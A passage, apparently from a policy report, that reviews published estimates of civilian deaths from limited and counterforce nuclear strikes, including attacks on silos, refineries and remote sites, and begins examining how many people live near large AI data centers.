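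Drell and von Hippel report how much the Pentagon's estimates changed when its analysts varied one assumption at a time. Surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts. Typical March winds gave three times as many casualties as typical June winds, and halving everyone's protection factor raised deaths by more than 50 percent. If these effects multiply, together they could change the estimate for much the same attack by a factor of about 18, for example from one million deaths to 18 million.

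Even the revised estimates assumed that about 60 percent of people would reach the best shelter in their area and that everyone would stay inside for 30 days. They also left out deaths from the breakdown of food, water and medical supplies.

The reply also included estimates of the military results, which the panel had asked about. The attack that would kill 5.6 million people would destroy only 42 percent of the silos. The one that would kill 18.3 million would destroy 80 percent and still leave more than 200 missiles for retaliation. Drell and von Hippel concluded that a militarily significant strike would kill millions of people. Their conclusion depends on silos being numerous and built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, which is not true of data centers.

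William Foster, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Joint Committee that the Pentagon had backed away from overly optimistic figures. He thought the idea of limited nuclear war was dangerous because the illusion of control made the consequences seem less unacceptable, which weakened deterrence. In a later letter to OTA, the Foreign Relations Committee credited the panel's review with "substantially improved analyses" at the Pentagon.

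The list of estimates also includes a much smaller attack, on five bases for heavy transport aircraft. One 200-kiloton warhead on each base would kill a total of 70,000 people, and one 1.2-megaton warhead on each would kill 210,000. Moving the aim points reduced the higher figure to 135,000. Even the lowest of these estimates, for an attack with only five warheads, is almost three times the top of Schlesinger's original range.

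### OTA's counterforce case

In 1979, OTA returned to the subject and surveyed the government's studies from the previous five years. The studies estimated that an attack on missile silos alone would kill between 2 million and 20 million Americans within 30 days. Most of these deaths would come from fallout downwind, because few people live close enough to the silos to be killed by the blast.

Much of the range in estimated deaths depends on the weapons used. OTA reports that two 550-kiloton air bursts per silo would kill about 1 percent of the American population, and that making one of them a surface burst would raise this to 3 percent. With three-megaton weapons, one air burst and one surface burst per silo would kill 8 percent, and two surface bursts would kill 10 percent. The death toll also depends on the weapon's design, because weapons that get more of their energy from splitting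 atoms produce more fallout.

Weather adds more uncertainty, since seasonal differences in wind alone could change the number of casualties by a factor of about three. Rain, hills and buildings also create local hot spots of fallout. OTA pointed out that nobody could predict the winds accurately even after the attack. People threatened only by fallout therefore cannot know which direction is safe, and a car in a traffic jam gives little protection, so evacuation is a poor choice for them.

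Shelter had the largest effect on the death toll in the studies that added bomber and submarine bases to the silos. As many as 22 million people would die if they had only the protection of their everyday lives, a protection factor of about 3. If everyone moved to shelters with a factor of at least 25, the toll could be as low as 2 million. OTA thought it more reasonable to assume that people would use the existing shelters near their homes, which gave 14 million deaths. It considered totals below 8 to 10 million quite optimistic. The highest totals were plausible only if the attack came without an earlier crisis in which people could learn how to protect themselves. A study finished too late for the survey estimated 8 to 12 million deaths without warning and 5 to 8 million with it.

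Some of the bases are so close to cities that attacking only military targets can in effect mean attacking several cities too. An attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the explosion itself, an attack on the submarine base near Charleston, South Carolina, over 200,000, and an attack on Mather Air Force Base, near Sacramento, over 600,000. OTA expected Charleston and Little Rock, Arkansas, to suffer damage like that in its single-weapon Detroit case. Little Rock would also get intense fallout from strikes on nearby missile silos.

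The studies estimated that between less than 1 percent and 5 percent of the Soviet population would die. OTA concluded that deaths could exceed 10 million there and reach 20 million in the United States, and that more than a million people would die in either country even in the best case. Estimated Soviet losses were lower partly because much of the fallout would drift over thinly populated land or into China. American missiles also carried smaller warheads, although OTA noted that American bombers carried large weapons, which would produce very heavy fallout if they exploded at the surface. Some of the difference may come from the population data. One agency used a coarser map of the Soviet population than another and got lower figures, though the two also made different assumptions about shelter and the attack.

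### OTA's oil-refinery case

The closest published parallel to an attack on data centers is OTA's study of an attack on oil refineries. OTA asked a contractor to plan a ten-missile attack that would do the greatest and longest-lasting economic damage, without trying to raise or lower civilian deaths. Together they chose oil refining because it was vital, easily damaged and concentrated in both countries. The Defense Department then calculated the casualties with its usual data and methods. OTA knew of no other recent study of a limited attack on economic targets.

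Each Soviet missile carried several large warheads, and the American missiles carried a similar number of much smaller ones. The results were:

| | Attack on the United States | Attack on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 80 | 73 |
| Total yield | 80 megatons | about 4 megatons |
| Refining capacity destroyed | 64 percent | 73 percent |
| Deaths if all are air bursts | 5.0 million | 836,000 to 1,458,000 |
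| Deaths if all are surface bursts | 3.2 million | 1,019,000 |
| Injuries | 3.9 to 4.9 million | 2.5 to 3.8 million |

As in OTA's Detroit cases, air bursts over the United States would kill more people than surface bursts. Surface bursts would kill about 2.9 million people immediately and another 312,000 through fallout. The fallout estimate assumes that many people would shelter in basements, subways and other protected places. Fallout deaths would also depend on whether the wind carried fallout from the Gulf Coast toward Atlanta, Miami, Cuba or Venezuela, and from New Jersey onto New York City. OTA also assumed that a tenth of the people in large cities had already left because of rising tension, but in a surprise attack they would still be there.

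The range for air bursts over the Soviet Union reflects uncertainty about housing. For the lower figure, OTA assumed that everyone lived in multistory buildings, which it considered closer to the truth, and for the higher one it assumed single-story houses. The surface-burst figure, also based on single-story houses, includes 722,000 prompt deaths and 297,000 deaths from fallout.

OTA used Philadelphia, which had two large refineries, to show what the totals meant in one place. About 155,000 people lived within two miles of the two explosions, and 135,000 of them would die. Within five miles, 410,000 of 785,000 people would die. The explosions would destroy or badly damage eight major hospitals. Nine more were two to three miles from the refineries, in the area with most of the injured, but rubble and fire would make them hard to reach. The city would also lose the rail link to its main food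 distribution center. All this harm would happen because the refineries were close to people, though it was not an aim of the attack. OTA expected similar damage in Houston, Los Angeles and Chicago.

OTA expected fewer deaths in the Soviet Union mainly because its refineries were farther from homes and the American warheads were smaller. The effect of distance appears to support remote siting, but the study cannot show how much it contributed. Under the two-thirds rule for blast area, the American warheads would cover only about an eighth as much ground as the Soviet ones. The difference in deaths was smaller, with Soviet deaths between a sixth and a third of the American figure. The smaller warheads could therefore account for the whole difference in deaths. However, many American refineries stood close together, so the areas of damage overlapped and the true gap in area was smaller.

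OTA did not present the refinery attack as likely, and some strategists doubted that anyone would fight this way. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976 that he could imagine Soviet leaders starting a controlled nuclear war against military targets, but could not believe they would hit industry and leave the military alone. A data center that trains military AI does not fit clearly into either category. For estimating deaths, the attacker's motive matters less than who lives nearby. In OTA's scenario, millions of people died even though the attack was aimed at refineries.

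### The Princeton studies

Daugherty and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters. They modeled about 100 one-megaton air bursts over each of three sets of American targets. The first set was the centers of the 100 largest urban areas. The second was 101 factories that a Pentagon contractor had ranked as the most important to military production. The third was 99 strategic sites other than missile silos: bases for bombers, refueling aircraft and nuclear-armed ships, weapons depots, and command and warning posts.

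The attack on city centers would have killed up to 56 million people. Attacking factories instead would not have greatly reduced the toll, because most of them were in large urban areas such as Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles. The researchers later estimated 11 to 29 million deaths for the attack on factories. Even the attack on strategic sites could have killed more than 10 million. Its targets included airfields for refueling aircraft near Chicago, Milwaukee and Phoenix, and the most important command posts, including the Pentagon and the White House. The attacks required only about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal.

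The Princeton group also modeled a full counterforce attack on the United States, with almost 3,000 warheads and 1,215 targets. They estimated 13 to 34 million deaths, and 25 to 64 million casualties including severe injuries and illnesses. The low estimates use the overpressure model and assume that people can tolerate more radiation than the high estimates do, which use the conflagration model. Near an air base, where many warheads would explode in a pattern, the group expected everyone within 13 to 17 kilometers to die.

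The Princeton group's model agrees fairly well with the Pentagon's when both use similar inputs. For an attack on silos alone, the Pentagon had estimated 5.6 million deaths with a fairly realistic level of shelter. The group's model gave 4.9 million when the group used a similar level of shelter, adopted the Pentagon's figure for the lethal dose of radiation and ignored cancer. This is the best evidence that the group, which openly opposed counterforce strategy, did not choose overly pessimistic assumptions. Most of the gap between the Pentagon's range of 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths and the group's range of 13 to 34 million comes from the mass-fire model, the lethal dose, cancer deaths and the list of targets. The Pentagon had left out most command posts, weapons depots and naval ports.

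The Princeton list also left out civilian airports that bombers might use in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States moved bombers to 40 civilian airports, many of them near major cities. Including such airports would have raised the estimated deaths considerably. By moving its forces to protect them, a government can bring likely targets closer to its own population.

Postol joined the group for a second study, Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* (1988), which covered both superpowers. It estimated that a Soviet attack would kill 12 to 27 million Americans and that an American attack, with slightly more than 4,000 warheads, would kill 15 to 32 million Soviet citizens. Survivors would suffer a further one to eight million cancer deaths over their lifetimes.

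OTA had expected geography to favor the Soviet Union because much of the fallout would drift over empty land. The 1988 study found that fallout deaths would be comparable in the two countries. Lethal fallout would cover a smaller share of Soviet territory, but much of it would land on the densely populated European part of the country, where many of the missile fields were. A country's average population density is therefore a poor guide to deaths from fallout.

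The group also divided the attacks by type of target, such as silos, bomber bases or depots. Striking just one type would kill at least a million people in all but one case, so dropping one or two types from the full attack would not make it humane. American commanders had reached a similar view long before. The article quotes General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told President Kennedy that "limiting attack to military targets has little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

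Studies of a war in Europe reached similar results. Arkin, von Hippel and Levi (1982), in *"Limited" Nuclear War in East and West Germany*, modeled two versions of a limited nuclear war there and found that even the most limited use with any military significance would kill many millions of people. The two Germanies were densely populated, so this finding is weak evidence about casualties at remote sites.

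### Newer estimates for missile silos

The Cold War studies used simple fallout models and average winds for a season or a month. In 2023 the physicist Sébastien Philippe, then at Princeton University, instead used archived weather data for each day of 2021. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* presents his results for an 800-kiloton surface burst at each of 450 American missile silos. His team tracked the fallout for 48 hours and added up the radiation dose over four days.

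The average estimate was 1.4 million deaths, with a range from 340,000 for an attack on July 1 to 4.6 million for one on December 2. The death toll could therefore vary more than thirteenfold with the day's weather, compared with about threefold in the studies that used typical monthly winds.

*Under the Nuclear Cloud*, by the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, maps the same simulations and gives an average of 1 to 2 million deaths if people can shelter with food and water for several days. According to Philippe's article, the number could be twice as high without adequate shelter. These totals include only deaths from acute exposure to fallout, not those from cancer or the prompt radiation of the explosions, and they don't account for whether the sick could get medical care.

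The new average is below most of the older estimates, but this doesn't mean the older studies exaggerated. The United States had 1,054 silos in the 1970s, and the Pentagon's mid-range attack on them used about three times the total yield of the attack Philippe modeled. Philippe also assumed that a dose of 4 grays (400 rad) kills half the people exposed to it, which is toward the upper end of the range the Princeton group considered.

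Almost everyone in North America is at some risk from the fallout. Most people live in places with about a 1 percent chance of an outdoor dose above 1 gray, enough to cause some early deaths. About three million could receive 8 grays or more, which is almost always fatal. The Daily Cardinal's *UW-Madison MacArthur Fellow warns of nuclear fallout risk* (2026) reports that Philippe's simulations also put people at risk in Wisconsin, which has no missile silos. The US Air Force's environmental review of its new silo-based missiles is more than 3,000 pages long but does not discuss what would happen if an enemy attacked them.

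China has also built missile silos in remote places. Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, studied three new fields with 270 silos, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. They assumed two 300-kiloton surface bursts per silo and again simulated every day of 2021. Even with shelter, an average of 4.6 million people in China would die, and about 14 million would die on the worst day. Without shelter, the average would be 18 million.

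Strikes on the Ordos field would cause about 70 percent of the deaths, although it has fewer than a third of the silos. Ordos is about 700 kilometers west of Beijing, and the high-altitude winds usually blow east. In some of the simulations, about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die even with advance warning to take shelter. When the wind blows southeast, dangerous fallout could reach Nanjing or Shanghai. Fallout could also kill up to 427,000 people in North Korea and 178,000 in Japan on the worst days for those countries.

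The attack on China uses less than half the total yield of the attack on American silos, yet it kills about three times as many people on average. The studies measure the dose over two weeks for China and four days for the United States, but most of a fallout dose arrives early, so the longer period probably explains only a small part of the difference. The larger reason is that more people live downwind in China. Surface bursts on this scale can endanger a capital city even when the site they hit is remote by any ordinary standard.

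Philippe and Stepanov caution that each explosion could produce between 0.3 and 2.4 times as much radioactive material as they assumed, depending on the weapon's yield and design. Newer fuses might allow warheads to destroy silos from slightly above the ground, which would cut the fallout by about half on average. Philippe and Stepanov still think millions could die.

### From hundreds of warheads to a few

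Apart from the attack on five transport bases, all these studies involve dozens, hundreds or thousands of warheads. An attack on AI data centers might involve only a few. Dividing each toll by the number of warheads gives a rough comparison:

| Attack | Warheads | Deaths per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| American silos, surface bursts (2023) | 450 | about 3,100 on average; 760 to 10,200 depending on the day |
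| New Chinese silos, surface bursts (2023) | 540 | about 8,500 on average |
| Soviet refineries, air bursts (1979) | 73 | 11,500 to 20,000 |
| American transport bases (1975) | 5 | 14,000 to 42,000 |
| American refineries, air bursts (1979) | 80 | about 63,000 |
| American arms factories, air bursts (1988) | 101 | 109,000 to 287,000 |

The studies assume different weapons and use different casualty models, so small differences in the table mean little. But the rate rises at least thirtyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and much of that increase must come from how many people live near the targets. This supports city avoidance, since a warhead aimed at an isolated silo kills far fewer people on average than one aimed at an urban factory.

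The averages for silos could be too low or too high for a single explosion. They could be too low because they leave out people the blast kills near the target, which matters little at a silo but could matter at a site with a large workforce. They could be too high because they come from attacks in which fallout from many explosions lands on the same places. Drell and von Hippel describe an attack on 150 silos in Missouri with 300 one-megaton surface bursts. With an average wind of 20 miles per hour, the fallout would be lethal to people indoors as far as the Illinois–Indiana border, and with a wind of 60 miles per hour it would reach Virginia. If a distant town received 3,000 rem from all 300 explosions together, each would have contributed about 10 rem on average, too little to make anyone noticeably ill.

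A single surface burst would therefore threaten cities over a shorter distance than an attack on a whole missile field, but it could still kill people well beyond the site. In 1954, fallout from a 15-megaton American test at Bikini Atoll reached fishermen 80 miles downwind, one of whom later died, and caused severe radiation effects among islanders 100 miles away. That bomb was far larger than the warheads in most of these studies, so the distances would be shorter for a smaller weapon. The number of deaths would depend on the yield, the wind and the towns downwind near the site.

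## Do smaller and more accurate weapons keep civilian deaths low?

Most of the weapons in those studies had yields of hundreds of kilotons. Defenders of restrained use reply that such figures are out of date because a modern weapon can land close enough to its target to do the same damage with a much smaller explosion. Their best-known estimate is that an attack on 20 Chinese missile silos could kill fewer than 700 people, while an earlier study of the same silos estimated millions of deaths. The low estimate assumes small explosions that stay clear of the ground in a place where few people live. Changing any of these conditions can greatly increase the death toll.

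### The case for low-yield weapons

"Low-yield" has no official limit, but it usually means less than about 10 kilotons. The political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College have made the fullest case for such weapons. *The Nukes We Need* (Lieber and Press 2009) starts with a conventional war that a nuclear-armed state is losing to the United States. The state's leaders expect prison or death if they lose, so they might use a few nuclear weapons to force a cease-fire. NATO planned to do much the same during the Cold War, when it believed Soviet conventional forces would overwhelm its own.

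If such a state struck an American airfield on Guam, the United States could threaten to destroy a city in return, but Lieber and Press doubt that anyone would believe the threat. Carrying it out would kill hundreds of thousands of civilians and leave the enemy's remaining weapons intact. They argue that a president needs a response he or she might really choose, and that the least bad one may be an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces that kills few civilians. They therefore consider low-yield weapons both more humane than large ones and better at deterring nuclear use.

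Greater accuracy makes lower yields possible. Under the cube-root rule for blast, a weapon that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the yield to produce the same overpressure there. The area exposed to any given overpressure is then a quarter as large. Lieber and Press develop this point in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017). Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017. They argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that accurate delivery allows nuclear attacks with "virtually no radioactive fallout". If so, the Cold War assumption that any use of nuclear weapons means mass slaughter is no longer always true.

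The argument still has supporters. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, says the United States and its allies could use accurate, low-yield weapons in several regional conflicts that they might face at once.

### Millions of deaths, or fewer than 700

Lieber and Press tested their claim against a 2006 study by the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The study simulated an American attack on the roughly 20 silos that then held China's long-range missiles. The Federation's *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (2006) reported as many as 11 million casualties, including the injured. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Pentagon Is Exaggerating China's Nuclear Capability* adds that the fallout would spread across three provinces. Lieber and Press give the study's death toll as 3 to 4 million. The silos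 were in the countryside, but the simulated weapons were large and exploded at ground level, so the wind carried lethal fallout over a wide area.

Lieber and Press modeled a strike on the same silos with low-yield air bursts instead of large surface bursts. They used the same Defense Department computer program, the Hazard Prediction and Assessment Capability (HPAC), which combines the size and height of an explosion with local weather and population data. Estimated deaths fell to fewer than 700. They tried several scenarios and found that the area of lethal fallout was so small that very few civilians would die whichever way the wind blew. They also warned readers to be skeptical of any model that depends on wind.

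This is a more than 4,000-fold drop. But the comparison changes both the yield and the height of the explosion, so we can't tell how much each contributes. It also covers only one group of rural silos. China has since built the three much larger silo fields that Philippe and Stepanov studied, and the one at Ordos is often upwind of Beijing. An estimate of fewer than 35 deaths per silo at the old sites may not hold at the new ones.

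### The National Research Council's estimates

*Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a National Research Council study that the US Congress requested, gives very different numbers. An earth penetrator burrows a few meters into the ground before it explodes. More of its energy goes into the ground, so it can damage a deep bunker as badly as a surface burst with 15 to 25 times the yield. Supporters hoped these weapons would also spare civilians.

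The council found that an earth-penetrating weapon would cause fewer casualties than a surface burst, but only because its yield could be smaller. No penetrator can go deep enough to contain the explosion, and at equal yield it causes about as many casualties as a surface burst. In the council's example of an attack on Washington, D.C., a 10-kiloton penetrator, less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, would kill or seriously injure about 100,000 people if everyone were outdoors. A 250-kiloton surface burst would kill or seriously injure 800,000. Cutting the yield 25-fold therefore reduced casualties only eightfold.

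The council then had government scientists estimate casualties at three hypothetical underground sites. One was 3 kilometers from the center of a city of about 3 million people, another was 60 kilometers from the nearest city and 13 kilometers from a small town, and the last was 20 kilometers from a small town. Across all the sites, yields and weather conditions, the estimates ran from hundreds of casualties to more than a million. For remote sites, they ran from hundreds at low yields to hundreds of thousands at high yields with an unfavorable wind.

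Part of this spread arises because the effect of yield depends on where people live. At the city site, a tenfold increase in yield only doubled the casualties, because even a small explosion reached the crowded center. At the two remote sites, the same increase multiplied casualties by 6 to 10, because the larger explosion affected towns that the smaller one did not reach. Lowering the yield therefore reduces casualties by a greater proportion at remote sites, which is a point in favor of both using low-yield weapons and avoiding cities.

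Wind accounts for much of the rest. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated how many people a 300-kiloton penetrator would kill under different wind directions if everyone were outdoors. Their totals include later deaths from cancer.

| Site | Deaths across all wind directions | Middle half of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km from the center of a city of 3 million | 1 to 2 million | 1.1 to 1.6 million |
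| 30 km northwest of that site | 50,000 to nearly 2 million | 60,000 to 900,000 |
| 60 km from the nearest city, 13 km from a small town | 15,000 to 800,000 | 20,000 to 90,000 |

At the city site, most of the victims are so close that the wind makes little difference to the total. At the site 30 kilometers away, the toll can be just as high if the wind blows toward the city, but it is a small fraction of that if the wind blows away. The most remote of the three sites usually has far fewer deaths, but a bad wind can raise its total about 50-fold.

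A smaller weapon does not remove this problem. At the most remote site in the table, a 10-kiloton penetrator would kill about 15,000 people with an unfavorable wind, as many as a 250-kiloton surface burst would kill with a favorable one. With the same wind, the larger weapon would kill between 4 and 40 times as many people as the smaller one, and 16 times as many on average. Even so, 15,000 deaths from one 10-kiloton explosion in a thinly populated area is hard to describe as a low toll.

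Whether people stay indoors and whether later cancer deaths are counted also affect the estimates more at remote sites than in cities. With everyone indoors, casualties fell by a factor of 2 to 8 at the remote sites and by at most 4 at the city site. Including later cancer deaths doubled the average death toll at the site 60 kilometers from a city but added less than 20 percent at the city site. A count that stops after a few weeks can miss half the deaths from a strike on a remote target.

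The council put the overall uncertainty of the casualty models behind these numbers at about a factor of 10. The models left out rain and the hot spots of fallout it creates. Because their designers had soldiers in mind, the models also didn't account for the greater sensitivity of small children and old people to radiation.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The disagreement comes from different inputs, not different software. The 2006 study used HPAC to estimate millions of deaths, Lieber and Press used it to estimate fewer than 700 in their version, and the council used it for many of its estimates.

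A rough calculation suggests that Lieber and Press's low estimate depends at least as much on keeping the fireball off the ground as on using a small weapon. At the council's remote sites, a hundredfold reduction in yield would cut casualties by a factor of 36 to 100. Lieber and Press found a drop of more than 4,000-fold, so if yield had the same effect at their silos, a further factor of at least 40 would have to come from something else. The only other change they describe is the switch from surface bursts to air bursts. Philippe and Stepanov expected a much smaller benefit at China's new silos, where they thought explosions slightly above the ground would cut fallout by only about half.

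The council agrees that a nuclear explosion high enough above the ground produces no significant local fallout unless it rains. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs both exploded high enough to avoid it, but the council estimates that they killed 68,000 of Hiroshima's 250,000 people and 38,000 of Nagasaki's 170,000. An air burst removes most of the danger to people far downwind but does little to protect those nearby. Lieber and Press's estimate is low partly because almost nobody lived close to the silos.

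Critics also doubt that the attack in the low estimate would work. In *Failure to Yield* (2010), Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Ivan Oelrich, whose organizations had published the 2006 study, argue that low-yield air bursts would not reliably destroy missile silos. Lieber and Press reply that air bursts can destroy silos, and that deaths would stay below 1,000 even if the Chinese silos were much stronger than they had assumed. The National Research Council's findings partly support the critics. It concluded that, to be highly effective against the hardest targets, a weapon must explode low enough to create some local fallout, however accurate it is. A very small weapon might still create little fallout. This dispute is about silos, so settling it would provide little evidence about other kinds of targets.

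### What has to go right

Casualty models usually describe an attack that goes as planned. The council assumed it was certain that the attacker would find and identify the target and that the weapon would arrive and explode as intended. It called these assumptions unrealistic. A failure could reduce the number of deaths if the weapon does not explode, or increase it if the weapon lands near a town or the attacker sends more weapons to make sure the target is destroyed.

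Modern guidance makes a large miss less likely. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Scott Sagan (2023) calls an early American submarine missile indiscriminate because it could land far enough from its target to kill many thousands of civilians. He expects today's more accurate weapons to do much less unintended harm. But Lieber and Press point out that jamming, air defenses and even bad weather can reduce accuracy in wartime. They argue that this favors nuclear weapons over conventional ones, since a nuclear weapon does not need a direct hit. It also weakens their casualty estimate, because under the cube-root rule, if the likely miss distance doubles, the attacker needs eight times the yield to be as sure of destroying the target.

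Keeping civilian deaths low also depends on good intelligence. Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon official, objects in *The Counterforce Fantasy* (2010) that the hard part of modern war is knowing where the target is, and that the United States had overlooked a whole nuclear facility in Iran. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that China, Iran and North Korea were all concentrating on missiles that move by road. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers without a single confirmed kill. Acton argues that conventional weapons are enough if the attacker knows where a missile is, and that nuclear weapons are useless if the attacker does not. Lieber and Press answer that a nuclear weapon can succeed with a less exact location. That may be true, but the attacker would then be making up for poor information by destroying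 a wider area instead of striking precisely.

This objection is weaker for a large building that cannot move. An attacker would still need to know what the building was being used for and how many people were in and around it. The National Research Council called the need for precise intelligence one of the more important sources of uncertainty and left it out of its analysis.

Fire is also largely missing from the published estimates. The council expected heat to cause significant casualties and called the spread of fire a "potential, but uncertain" effect, but gave no separate estimate of deaths from it. Lieber and Press discuss their result in terms of fallout and do not mention fire. In a city, this omission could be serious if the conflagration model is right. Open country has fewer buildings to burn but may have other fuel. The council thought an explosion in a forest was virtually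 certain to cause fire damage beyond the range of blast damage. The number of deaths would depend on the season, the roads and how many homes were among the trees.

Defenders can fairly answer that a model with everyone outdoors is deliberately pessimistic, and that real commanders would try to reduce the harm. The National Research Council noted that a commander might be able to warn of the attack, and estimated that waiting for a favorable wind could cut casualties from fallout by a factor of up to 100. But the forecast would have to be right, the wind would have to stay steady, and leaders may not be able to wait during a war. A warning might also give the other side time to organize its defenses. The council added that a nuclear explosion in a densely populated city would always cause many casualties.

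### Would a state use its smallest weapon?

The United States has several low-yield nuclear weapons. Sagan describes the B61-12, an adjustable-yield bomb for American bombers and NATO aircraft. Its lowest setting is about 0.3 kilotons, roughly 2 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States has also put low-yield warheads on some of its submarine missiles. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, defended these warheads in a department paper, *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2020).

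Russia has the largest stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which American officials have estimated at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads. Shorter-range weapons do not necessarily have low yields. Analysts believe that many of Russia's have low or adjustable yields, but Russia does not publish the figures.

The Chinese case is the most uncertain. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon has judged that China probably wants a lower-yield warhead and that the DF-26, an accurate intermediate-range missile, is a likely carrier. China has not confirmed that it has such a weapon. Lieber and Press argue that the technology behind accurate delivery is within reach of Russia, China and others, but their casualty estimates are for American weapons. Casualties near a site in the United States would depend on which weapons Russia or China had and chose to use.

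A government that owns small nuclear weapons may still use large ones. According to Kristensen and his colleagues, the bombs and cruise missiles for American long-range bombers had yields from 0.3 to 1,200 kilotons in 2010. They argue that the warheads on American ballistic missiles have high yields partly because planners want to be absolutely certain of destroying a silo. Even Lieber and Press, the leading advocates of low-casualty strikes, want to keep some high-yield weapons for circumstances so dire that civilian deaths would not be a major concern.

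Lieber and Press (2023) move further from the restrained position in their later paper, *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*. They urge the United States to reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting enemy civilians, as one way to avoid a costly arms race with both Russia and China. Keith Payne (2023), an American nuclear strategist, rejects that proposal and argues for threatening an opponent's military forces and other tools of power while avoiding cities. Both positions concern which threat deters best, and neither can guarantee what a government would do after deterrence had failed.

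The estimate of fewer than 700 deaths also leaves out any deaths from retaliation. Lieber and Press acknowledge that even a small chance of one enemy warhead surviving would make any American leader hesitate. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the same 20 Chinese missiles could cause as many as 40 million casualties if China launched them at the United States.

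## How many people live and work near large AI data centers?

A few AI campuses are in areas almost as sparsely populated as those around the Chinese silos in Lieber and Press's low estimate. But the five largest operating campuses are all within about 25 miles of a city of at least 100,000 people, and the world's biggest concentration of data centers is in the suburbs of Washington, D.C. In China, two of the best-known inland hubs are on the outskirts of regional capitals with millions of residents.

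### All American data centers

The broadest figures come from the Pew Research Center. In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) compared data center locations from Data Center Map, an industry database, with Census Bureau maps. The database listed more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 planned ones in February 2026. Seets and Radde found that 38 percent of Americans, roughly 130 million people, live within five miles of an operating data center. They classed 87 percent of the operating sites as urban and 67 percent of the planned ones as rural.

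Most of these are ordinary data centers, many of them small, so the 38 percent figure is a poor guide to how many people live near a frontier AI campus. The figure is high mainly because data centers cluster in big cities, where hundreds of thousands of people can live within five miles of a single site (an area of about 79 square miles). Nine in ten data centers are within five miles of another one.

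The planned sites would increase the number of data centers by about half but would put only another 4 percent of Americans within five miles of one. Some of the new sites are close to existing data centers, so the people near them are already counted. Others are in places where few people live.

A New York University study seems to contradict this picture. *Inside the Urban Machine*, the NYU Tandon engineering school's announcement of the study, reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 data centers are inside metropolitan or micropolitan statistical areas and concludes that "The cloud lives downtown." Maurizio Porfiri, who led the research, said it challenged the common belief that data centers are in the middle of nowhere.

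Both studies use the same database, but they define a city differently. Pew uses the Census Bureau's urban areas, which are groups of densely settled blocks with at least 2,000 housing units or 5,000 people, and counts everywhere else as rural. The other study uses metropolitan and micropolitan areas, which consist of whole counties. A metropolitan area has an urban core of at least 50,000 people, plus neighboring counties with strong commuting ties to it, while a micropolitan area has a core of 10,000 to 50,000. Farmland 30 miles from a city center can therefore be both rural and metropolitan.

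The NYU count also mixes operating and planned sites. It includes 667 in Virginia, close to Pew's total of 685, and only 398 of Pew's were operating.

The two studies nearly agree when the same definition is used. According to the supplement to *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo, Rozhkov and colleagues, 2026), 73.5 percent of the sites are inside Census urban areas. The figure for Pew's operating and planned sites combined is about 69 percent.

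The supplement also reports that 92.9 percent of all sites are inside an urban area or within 5 kilometers (about 3 miles) of one. Many of the sites that Pew calls rural must therefore be just outside a town or suburb. Because the effects of a nuclear explosion can extend for miles, this distance is more informative than the urban or rural label. But the nearest urban area might be a town of 5,000 or a city of five million, so this measure cannot replace a count of the people at each distance.

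### The move to less crowded places

Developers are now building data centers in less densely populated places. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, matched data centers to census tracts, small areas that typically have a few thousand residents. They used 2020 population figures throughout, so the changes below come only from where developers build.

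| Opening date | Average density of the host tracts (people per square mile) | Share of tract residents who are rural |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2023 | about 4,000 | 8 percent |
| 2024–2025 | about 1,600 | 22 percent |
| 2026–2030 (planned) | about 1,000 | 41 percent |

The new facilities are also much larger. Those that opened from 2010 to 2023 had an average capacity of 21 megawatts, while those opening from 2024 to 2030 average around 100.

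This supports the claim that AI computing is moving away from densely populated areas, with some qualifications. Density varies so much among the planned sites that the average describes few of them well. Many are probably in nearly empty tracts, while a few crowded ones pull the average up. Developers will also not build everything they have announced. If they did, American data centers would use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as McKinsey, a consulting firm, has forecast. Finally, a site in a large, sparsely populated rural tract can be near a town that belongs to a different tract.

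Large AI campuses can be built in more places than many other data centers. InnovationMap's *Your data center is either closer than you think or much farther* summarizes research by Tommy Pan Fang of Rice University and Shane Greenstein of Harvard. Hospitals and financial firms often need a data center in their own city to get fast connections and comply with regulations. Cloud companies can run large facilities from a distance, and training an AI model does not require nearby users.

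But a campus needs a lot of electricity, which can lead developers to build closer to cities. NYU Tandon reports that local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of where data centers are. Closed coal plants near cities attract developers because the power lines and grid connections are still there.

### The largest AI campuses

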